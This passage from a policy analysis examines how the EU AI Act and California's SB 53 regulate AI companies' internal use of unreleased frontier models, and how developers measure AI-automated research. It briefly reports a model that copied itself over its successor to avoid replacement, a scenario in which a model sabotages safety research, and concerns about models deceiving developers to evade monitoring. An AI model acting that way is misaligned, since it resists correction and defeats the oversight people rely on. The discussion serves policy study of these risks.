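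The case against the broad reading starts with the wording of the articles. Article 2 covers AI systems that are placed on the market or put into service, but it covers models only when they are placed on the market. A court would normally assume that legislators left out "putting into service" for models on purpose. The definition in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market. The broad reading needs a recital to overcome both provisions, and under EU case law a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it.

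Pistillo relies on that same case law elsewhere to set aside recital 109, on the ground that it conflicts with Article 2(6). Recital 109 appears to excuse anyone who merely uses a model for scientific research, which would make the research exemption much wider. A company's lawyers could set aside recital 97 in the same way. Pistillo's best answer is that recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means and contradicts nothing. But a judge would have to accept that reading "supply on the market" to include giving a tool to one's own employees explains the term rather than changes it.

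The Commission has not been entirely consistent either. In an answer on its website, it states that research, development and prototyping before a system or model "is released on the market" are not subject to the Act. This simplified summary for the public carries less weight than the guidelines, but a company would quote it.

Geography may be the most practical obstacle to applying the Act to internal use. The Act defines putting into service as supply for own use "in the Union". If an American company's staff use a model only in San Francisco, it is hard to see what the company has supplied in Europe. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign systems whose output is used in the Union, and Pistillo suggests that it could apply when a European office uses research results that an AI system produced abroad. But that provision mentions only systems, not models, and the Act imposes few requirements on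 research systems.

The broad reading looks somewhat stronger where staff in the Union use a model with systemic risk, because the recital's statement that such models are always covered would have little effect if in-house use could never count. The narrow reading looks stronger for a model that stays in California and never goes on sale. Even Pistillo, whose employer wants internal deployment regulated, calls the question open. The guidelines cannot settle it because, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains, they are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

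### The sample model, month by month

Suppose the sample model's developer is an American company that has signed the code. In the first month, only its staff in California use the model. In the second, the company gives access to researchers in Dublin.

| Stage | If internal use can count as placing on the market | If only supply to others counts |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company notifies the Commission and starts assessing risks | The same, because it plans a release |
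| Month 1: staff in California | Risk assessment continues; no model report is due yet | The same |
| Month 2: researchers in Dublin join | The model counts as placed on the market, and the model report is due | The use is still research before release |
| Month 3: the model gains new tools | The company reassesses the risks and updates its report if the change is material | The company reassesses the risks but has no report to update |
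| Month 4: the company prepares the release | The AI Office has had a report for about two months | The company writes its first report |
| Release | The company updates its report | The report is due and must describe the earlier internal use |

The Commission should learn that a large model is coming well before any employee uses it. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass 10^25 operations. The sample model passes that mark no later than a tenth of the way through its training, and the company knows this before training starts because it has to book the chips in advance. The provider does not have to explain in the notification what its staff will do with the model.

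On the narrow reading, the AI Office learns about the four months of research only after it ends. The Office could still use the account to judge how the company will treat its next model. But it could not have questioned the decision to let the current model edit training code, and if that model had altered its successor, the successor might already be in use.

Suppose the company cancels the release in the fourth month and keeps the model. On the narrow reading, the model report never falls due, even though staff keep using the model as before. A company with something awkward to report would therefore have a reason to do this. On the broad reading, cancelling the release changes very little once the Dublin office has access.

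Whether the Act applies could depend more on whether the company moves the Dublin researchers' work to California than on whether it ever sells the model. A developer that wanted to avoid the Act could probably restrict a model to its American offices, though this would be less convenient.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

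A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, came into force a few days before these powers did. It mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the National Law Review describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged. Legislators could have used the package to clarify how the Act treats internal models, but they seem not to have done so.

Stan wrote that the Commission can now evaluate models before release. That seems right for a model that the company has told the Commission it will sell. If the company plans to use the model only internally, the Commission's power depends on whether the Act covers such models, which is disputed, and the Commission would first have to find out that the model exists.

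The first months of enforcement do not appear to have settled how the Act applies to internal use. In mid-September Andrš was still arguing that unreleased models may fall under it, and she would have had little need to if a decision had resolved the point. If the Commission formally requested documents about an internal-only model, it would have to commit to a reading of recital 97, and a company that refused the request could take the question to the EU's courts.

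## How California's SB 53 came to cover internal use, 2024 to 2026

California's SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, so it leaves less to inference than the EU's law. It requires large frontier developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risk from their staff's use of frontier models, and to send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. A year earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have regulated companies' use of their own models more strictly. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

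### SB 1047 and a company's own use

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before using such a model or offering it to others, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm" and put reasonable safeguards in place, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing that June. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. From 2028, the developer would also have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before using or offering the model.

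Under that text, the sample model's developer would have had to finish its assessment before the four months of staff use began. Before training started, it would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. If someone stole the weights and this made a critical harm more likely, the developer would have had to tell the state within 72 hours.

The June text's ban on models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm covered only commercial or public use, so a company that found such a risk might still have used the model for its own research. Later amendments seem to have closed this gap. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, describes the vetoed bill as prohibiting "releasing or using" such models.

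California legislators were considering duties that begin before a model's release seven months before METR published its post on the subject. The policy reports of 2025 therefore cannot have introduced the idea to California, though they may have refined it. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, the youth-led group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, went on to sponsor SB 53.

In vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it lacked an empirical basis. These objections had little to do with internal use. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

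### The working group's passage on internal deployment

After the veto, Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on 17 June. The report summed up its approach as "trust but verify".

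The three-sentence passage on internal deployment that mattered most in the legislature argues that capable AI systems may learn to deceive and so evade the oversight meant to keep them safe. It concludes that oversight should cover internal testing and safety controls as well as what a system produces for outsiders. It adds that policies on internal deployment "are common for high-risk emerging technologies".

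This is a weak argument for a new legal duty. The passage describes deception as a risk unique to AI, but its precedents come from technologies that cannot deceive anyone, so they don't help with catching a system that hides what it is doing.

Apollo Research had made the same comparison with other industries first, in April, after the group's draft and before its final report. The passage, as the Assembly's staff quoted it, gives no source for the claim, so it is unclear whether the group took it from Apollo.

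Bommasani, Singer and colleagues also argued more broadly for disclosure, citing the history of tobacco. Cigarette companies knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. AI companies likewise know more than anyone else about the risks of their models, and the group wanted that knowledge to reach "policymakers and external experts". This argument is especially strong for a model that outsiders cannot try.

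### From whistleblowers to internal use

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). For its first six months, the bill was modest. The 27 March version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), protected employees who reported "critical risks" at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

That version did not require companies to assess or disclose their internal use. Its definition of critical risk covered a developer's "development, storage, or deployment" of a model, but not use of the model. An employee who thought an unreleased model was escaping its developer's control could still have reported it, since the model would have been in development or storage. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May.

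The amendments of 8 July, three weeks after the working group's final report, introduced the phrase "internal use" to the bill. They required a large developer to publish a safety protocol describing how it tested for catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, "including risks resulting from a foundation model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer also had to post any assessment of that risk on its website, on a schedule it chose. The amendments also added "use" to the definition of catastrophic risk.

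The clause takes the phrase "circumventing oversight mechanisms" from the working group. The Assembly privacy committee's staff quoted the group's passage to explain why companies should publish these assessments, and added that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment. The sponsors said in a statement from Encode AI (2025) that the amendments would put into law both the group's recommendations and voluntary promises the largest companies had already made. The statement did not single out internal use.

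The evidence for other sources of the internal-use clause is weaker. Staff cited *AI 2027* in a footnote to the committee's September analysis, so at least one of the forecasts had readers in the Assembly. But they cited it on how soon artificial general intelligence might arrive, not on the internal-use clause. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, also registered its support for the bill. The same analysis cites an experiment by Apollo's researchers in which a model due for replacement copied itself over its successor. This is evidence that Apollo's work on scheming reached the committee, but not that its report on internal deployment did. Neither Apollo nor METR is on the list of registered supporters.

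On 16 July Wiener agreed to further amendments. Companies would have to disclose the capability thresholds they used and tell the attorney general when a model first crossed some of them, which could easily happen before release. From 2030, an outside auditor would check each year whether a company was following its own protocol. This would have been the first outside review of how companies handled internal use since the one proposed in SB 1047.

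### The September amendments

Neither of those checks survived. The successive official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that amendments removed the audits on 2 September and added the confidential summaries three days later.

| Version | Duty on internal use | Who would see the risk assessments | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2025 | None, though employees may report critical risks | Nobody outside, unless an employee reports | No |
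| 8 July | Describe tests; publish assessments | The public, on the developer's own schedule | No |
| 17 July | The same | The public | Every year from 2030 |
| 2 September | The same | The public | No |
| 5 September, later enacted | Describe the approach; send summaries to the state | The Office of Emergency Services | No |

Under the amendments of 5 September, companies send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state agency that coordinates California's response to disasters. Companies no longer have to publish the assessments. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and OES must limit access to staff who need to know what they contain.

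*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for the September hearing, lists this among a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns". In July, committee staff had written that the bill would create a "holistic" framework giving insight into the whole process from training to release. They adjusted that description to match the changes, writing in September that the bill would give "some insight".

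Confidentiality is defensible, since companies can be franker in private and the July text already let them redact what they published. The new version also set a default interval of three months, while the July text let each company choose any number of days. But the state receives only a summary, and the external experts the working group wanted to inform receive nothing.

Other amendments narrowed what counts as a reportable incident. In July, the bill covered any theft of a model's weights, but by September it covered theft only if it led to death or bodily injury. If someone steals the sample model's weights in the second month and only keeps them, the company does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. METR and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had both treated theft as one of the main dangers of an unreleased model, and even SB 1047 would have required companies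 to report it.

The July version of the bill also treated any case of a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring as a reportable incident. The enacted law counts such deception only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Companies therefore don't have to report trivial cases, but each company has to judge how serious its own model's deception was.

The amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. But they strengthened the bill in one respect, by requiring companies to comply with their published frameworks as well as write and implement them. A company that broke its own promises about internal use would therefore break the law.

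### The hearing on 11 September

The changes were large enough to send the bill back to the privacy committee for a second hearing two days before the final vote. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener told the committee that companies would confidentially send OES their assessments of models that were "internally used" but not deployed, instead of publishing them. He said he had worked on the amendments with stakeholders and Newsom's administration, and Adam Billen of Encode also described them as negotiated with both. Neither man said who had asked for confidentiality.

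Anthropic supported the bill. Its letter to the committee listed the confidential summaries among the bill's requirements and argued that the law would formalise what Anthropic and many other leading companies already did. It warned that companies might otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic had an interest in the bill, since a rule it already followed would require little change from it while binding its rivals. Even so, the worry about competition is a good reason for a rule that applies to everyone.

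The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They called quarterly reporting unnecessary and feared that criminals or foreign states would break into OES's files. "Without ironclad safeguards", they wrote, the requirements could make people less safe.

The danger of a break-in is real, because the office would hold accounts of weaknesses at several leading companies in one place. The trade groups' claim that the working group had warned against this level of disclosure is less convincing. In the passage they quoted, the working group advises care over specific vulnerabilities and recommends telling those who can fix them before any "broader disclosure". That is a reason not to publish such details, and the bill no longer required companies to publish them.

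The committee's members hardly discussed internal use at the bill's last hearing, although the provision covering it made SB 53 unusual. Diane Dixon, the vice-chair, asked whether the bill would stifle innovation, what the worst outcome might be, and why the large companies had taken no position. Wiener said he could not speak for the companies. The committee approved the bill 12–1, the Assembly passed it 59–7 the next day, and the Senate agreed to the amendments 29–8 on 13 September.

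### What the enacted law requires

A large frontier developer has to publish a frontier AI framework, and three of the subjects it must cover concern unreleased models directly:

- how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight;
- how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally";
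- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by outsiders or its own staff.

The law sets no standard for any of these. A company could write that a committee of three executives reviews each model for an hour before staff use it, and that would count as describing its approach. The attorney general could not penalise the company for having a weak process, only for failing to follow it. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) read the duty slightly more strictly in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, a commentary for Carnegie. They think the framework must explain why the company believes its measures are adequate.

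The second duty is to send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company communicates to OES in writing. This covers only assessments the company has made, so a company whose framework provides for few will have few to summarise.

The third channel is incident reporting. A developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer must state in the report whether the incident was associated with internal use. If a model sabotaged safety research, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, the company would have to report this only after it had noticed the sabotage, recognised it as deception aimed at its controls, and concluded that it materially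 raised the risk of catastrophe. The sabotage would also have to occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

Employees can also report, but the enacted protection is narrower than in the March version. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer without those duties who notices a model altering training code may not qualify.

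The definition of catastrophic risk also limits all of these duties. The harm must come from help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model that evades control. A cyberattack in which an employee directs an unrestricted internal model seems to fall outside the definition, because a person is supervising the model. The July text, which applied to models that "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, would have covered it.

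The law also does not cover a small group of executives who use a secret model to gather power, unless their plans involve one of the listed harms. It does not mention automated AI research either. The September analysis mentions that an advanced system might create its own successor, but the law's duties apply to such work only if it could lead to weapons, autonomous crime or a model out of control. A company that privately doubles the pace of its research does not have to report the speedup itself.

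### Four months of staff use

The sample model's developer must already have a framework when staff begin using the model. If four months of AI research counts as extensive use, the developer must carry out whatever review its framework prescribes before the research starts. It does not have to tell anyone outside the company about the model when staff begin using it.

The public transparency report comes later because the law requires developers to publish it before or when "deploying a new frontier model". Staff use does not count as deployment. Under the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, neither does giving an outside evaluator access to the model, if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The report is therefore due when the model is released at the end of the fourth month.

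In the meantime OES should receive at least one summary if the company reports every three months, since any four-month period contains at least one reporting date. On a six-month schedule the chance of a report in those four months drops to two in three, and on a yearly schedule to one in three, assuming the company does not time its models around its reports. What counts as a "reasonable" schedule could therefore decide whether the state learns about the model while it is still private.

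| Stage | What the public sees | What OES receives |
|---|---|---|
| Before staff use | The company's general framework | Nothing about this model |
| Months 1 to 3 | Nothing new | A summary on the next quarterly date, if the company has assessed its internal use |
| Month 4 | Nothing new | In about a third of cases, a second summary |
| Release | The transparency report | Further summaries if staff keep using the model |

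If the company cancelled the release and kept the model for itself, it would never owe a transparency report, but it would keep sending summaries to OES for as long as staff used the model and the company assessed the risk. California's law is firmer here than a narrow reading of the EU's, under which a company that cancels a release never owes a model report.

It is less clear what the transparency report, published when the model goes on sale, must reveal about those four months. The report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments the company made under its framework, which include its assessment of internal use. Read literally, this requirement would make the company publish what it had earlier told OES in confidence. But the committee's staff understood the September amendments as removing internal-use assessments from public disclosure, and a company would surely rely on that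 reading.

### Terms the law leaves open

SB 53 defines neither "extensively" nor "internal use". Five researchers who run ten thousand copies of a model to rewrite training code use it far more intensively than five thousand employees who ask it to tidy their emails. A company that measured extent by the number of staff with access would review the employees' use and could skip the researchers'. Computing power, the number of copies running at once and the permissions they hold would be better measures for the risks that worried Apollo.

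The gap affects only the prior review. The separate clause on managing risk from internal use has no such qualifier, so the framework must also cover light use. But the prior review is the part of the law closest to METR's request for a check before wide internal use.

No state agency is responsible for defining "extensively". An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but the September amendments removed that power. Starting in January 2027, the Department of Technology will make yearly recommendations to the legislature on how to define "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "extensively". In practice, each company will decide what the word means unless the attorney general challenges its interpretation in court.

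Wiener's account of the bill creates another uncertainty. At the hearing, he spoke of models "not deployed but internally used", which suggested that the summaries covered only unreleased models. The text has no such limit, and a court would normally start with the text, but a company that wanted to send shorter summaries could still quote him.

The threshold of 10^26 operations leaves a gap earlier in a model's development. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but a model becomes a frontier model only once its training has exceeded the threshold. If researchers start using a partly trained version at 0.9 × 10^26 operations, they are arguably not yet using a frontier model. The same goes for a smaller, specialised model that a company trains only to do AI research. Singer and Phillips-Robins warned that more efficient algorithms could allow riskier models to stay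 below the threshold.

### The first year in force

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Little evidence about its internal-use provisions has emerged since then, partly because of how the legislature designed them. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual report by January 2027, but that report covers critical safety incidents. The law does not require the office to publish even an anonymised count of the internal-use summaries that companies send it. A journalist could not easily find out whether every company has sent a summary or how good the summaries are.

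Anthropic published a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, who was Encode's general counsel when it sponsored SB 53, criticized the framework as weaker than the policy and for having no binding provisions on internal deployments. The blogger thezvi reported the criticism in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* in October 2026, along with a long reply from Dario Amodei, who cited Anthropic's support for SB 53 as evidence of the company's good faith.

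Calvin was arguing with Anthropic over a draft federal bill at the time, so his description is that of a critic. But SB 53 does give companies a reason to do what he describes, because it penalises them for breaking the promises in their frameworks and does not require those promises to be ambitious. A careful lawyer would advise keeping the legally binding document short and putting the bolder commitments elsewhere.

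In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods. The dispute was over the meaning of a document that OpenAI had written and could change, provided it published the new version within 30 days and justified the change.

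The fines are also small for companies of this size. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, about the smallest the law covers, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The threat of reputational damage is probably a stronger deterrent, but it works poorly for summaries that nobody outside OES can read.

Some observers thought from the start that disclosure would not be enough. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, granted that the law held companies to their own commitments but called "mere transparency" insufficient. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, observed that no specific legal constraint limited what companies could do with AI systems produced by automated research. SB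 53 was already in force, but it requires companies only to describe and report their internal use and forbids none of it. The essay recommended no limits because its author doubted that policymakers could design good ones.

### Carnegie's report and Newsom's proposals

In November 2026 a group convened by Carnegie published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to implementing SB 53. The group defends the law as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. It considers several basic questions unsettled, including how detailed a framework should be and how the state should sort incident reports. It also argues that California needs more outside evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

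Singer and Phillips-Robins had anticipated the second of these needs in October 2025, when they noted that the bar for reporting an incident was much higher than in earlier drafts of the bill and might leave governments with too little information.

The guide is an insider's account. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the working group's report and the guide. Cuéllar, who co-led the working group, helped write the guide before he moved to Anthropic. Michael Chen, another of its writers, now works at OES, the office that receives the summaries. They know the law very well, but their ties to it make the guide a poor source on whether its approach was right.

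By then Newsom had decided that the state should go further. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported that he issued an executive order in September 2026 telling agencies to draft stronger recommendations, the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI published new figures and incidents from their own research. The recommendations, released on 18 November, would have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also let the state order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

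SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, included independent checks and a shutdown capability. SB 53 also included outside audits until 2 September 2025. If legislators adopted the new proposals, an independent tester could examine the sample model during its four months of staff use, which no one outside the company has a right to do now. Newsom has already signed two bills that might supply the testers. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

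The recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which Random Lengths News describes as a model designing its successor "without human input". A cap limited to that would not affect the sample model if people still chose its experiments and approved its changes. To cover the automated research that companies were doing in 2026, the legislature would have to decide how much human direction is enough and how an inspector could measure it.

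## Developers' targets for automated research and their own rules for internal use, 2025 to 2026

Forecasters had argued for more than a year about when AI companies would automate their own research. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the company's internal goals, which according to Kwon and Casper were to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

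A target differs from a forecast because the company can work towards it. OpenAI decides how many chips and people to assign to the goal and what counts as success.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), a 6 September post, that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It used "intern" to mean a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities, judged the results and decided whether to deploy a model.

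OpenAI's researchers had come to rely on AI agents. By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure counts an agent's hours equally whether or not it solves the problem.

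OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. These interventions are consistent with the claim, since an intern works under direction. But the results only weakly support the part of the definition about tasks lasting a few days, because eight hours is only one working day.

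The post also includes everyday evidence that is harder to exaggerate. Researchers asked fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting had fewer people attend, and one ended its sessions to work on other improvements. Agents seem to have taken over much of this technical help, but they did very little high-level planning.

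OpenAI was fairly open about the limits of its figures. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot. OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than these measures suggested because the tasks hardest to automate would become the bottleneck.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning at the same time. He called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, but it kept the March 2028 target.

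### Anthropic's evidence from its own staff

Three months earlier, in June 2026, Anthropic had published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark. The essay gives no date for a fully automated researcher. It presents internal data on how much research the company already delegates to Claude, including the share of merged code that Claude writes.

A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, reasoned that if each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, such as planning, Amdahl's law limits the gain even when coding is instant. Output could rise eightfold only if that other work had taken at most an eighth of an engineer's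 time in 2024. So either the other work also got faster, or much of the new code needs less thought than the old code did.

The essay also reports a March poll of 130 research staff. Their median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Favaro and Clark expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. This was reasonable, because programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

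Repeated tests are more informative, because the task stays the same while the model changes. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The results show that Claude became much better at this kind of work within a year, but they don't mean that real training runs became 52 times faster, because the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

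Anthropic also gave Claude agents the open safety research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23 per cent of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

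Choosing what to investigate is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's choice to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

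### The meaning of "leads"

In September Anthropic added a regular measure, a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part in the work, to level 5, where it works with no person involved. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

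Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the earlier figure at 1 per cent in March. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. "Leads" could mislead a casual reader, because at level 4 a person still gives Claude the task.

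Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, drawing on internal records such as Slack messages. Small errors in the ratings could hardly explain a rise from almost nothing to a quarter. But the scale has discrete levels, so a modest improvement in Claude could move many tasks from just below level 4 to just above it. At least 64 per cent of the work was still at level 3 in August, so another large jump could happen in the same way, and the index would then rise much faster than research itself.

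### Whether progress has doubled

None of these figures measures how fast the models themselves improve. That rate matters for Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, the company crosses a threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

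Anthropic stated in its August 2026 Risk Report, a public assessment of the dangers from its models, that AI was speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". This was the most direct evidence from any developer that a rapid feedback loop had not begun.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from one indicator in the private version that progress was 1.97 times as fast. The measurements are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public denial sounded firmer than the evidence allowed.

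In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought the section overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The assessment, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated that progress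 was about 2 times as fast, and possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Whether she is right depends partly on how one reads the policy. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic could therefore argue that AI has not yet doubled the pace. Cotra reads the policy as requiring that overall progress double and that AI be the plausible reason, which fits the wording she reports better.

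According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early-warning threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

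Anthropic's released models alone showed a smaller acceleration. Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models could support a case for steady progress, apart from a jump at Mythos, but not once the internal models are included. In 2025, policy reports had argued in general terms that outsiders cannot judge an AI company by its products, and the difference between these two estimates is a measured example.

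In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Cotra reached a similar figure by estimating how much research labour would have to increase to double the pace of AI progress. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each used to supply half the progress and computing power grows as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and computing power for experiments also grows as before, algorithmic progress speeds up only by the square root of the increase in labour, so labour must rise between fourfold and ninefold.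 She settles on about tenfold because the easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

The agreement between 10 and 12 doesn't make the polls reliable. Cotra calls her number very uncertain, and researchers would need a much smaller boost if experiments matter less than she assumes.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the assessment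 "is missing too much". There is therefore stronger public evidence for the benchmark trend than for the explanation of it.

McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much. He promised that the company would soon publish an analysis, including where it stood relative to its policy. Anthropic had already told investors, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

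### What the companies' rules require

A threshold matters only if crossing it changes how the company uses its models. The leading developers' frameworks measure automated research in different ways.

| Framework | Level of automated research | What the company must do internally |
|---|---|---|
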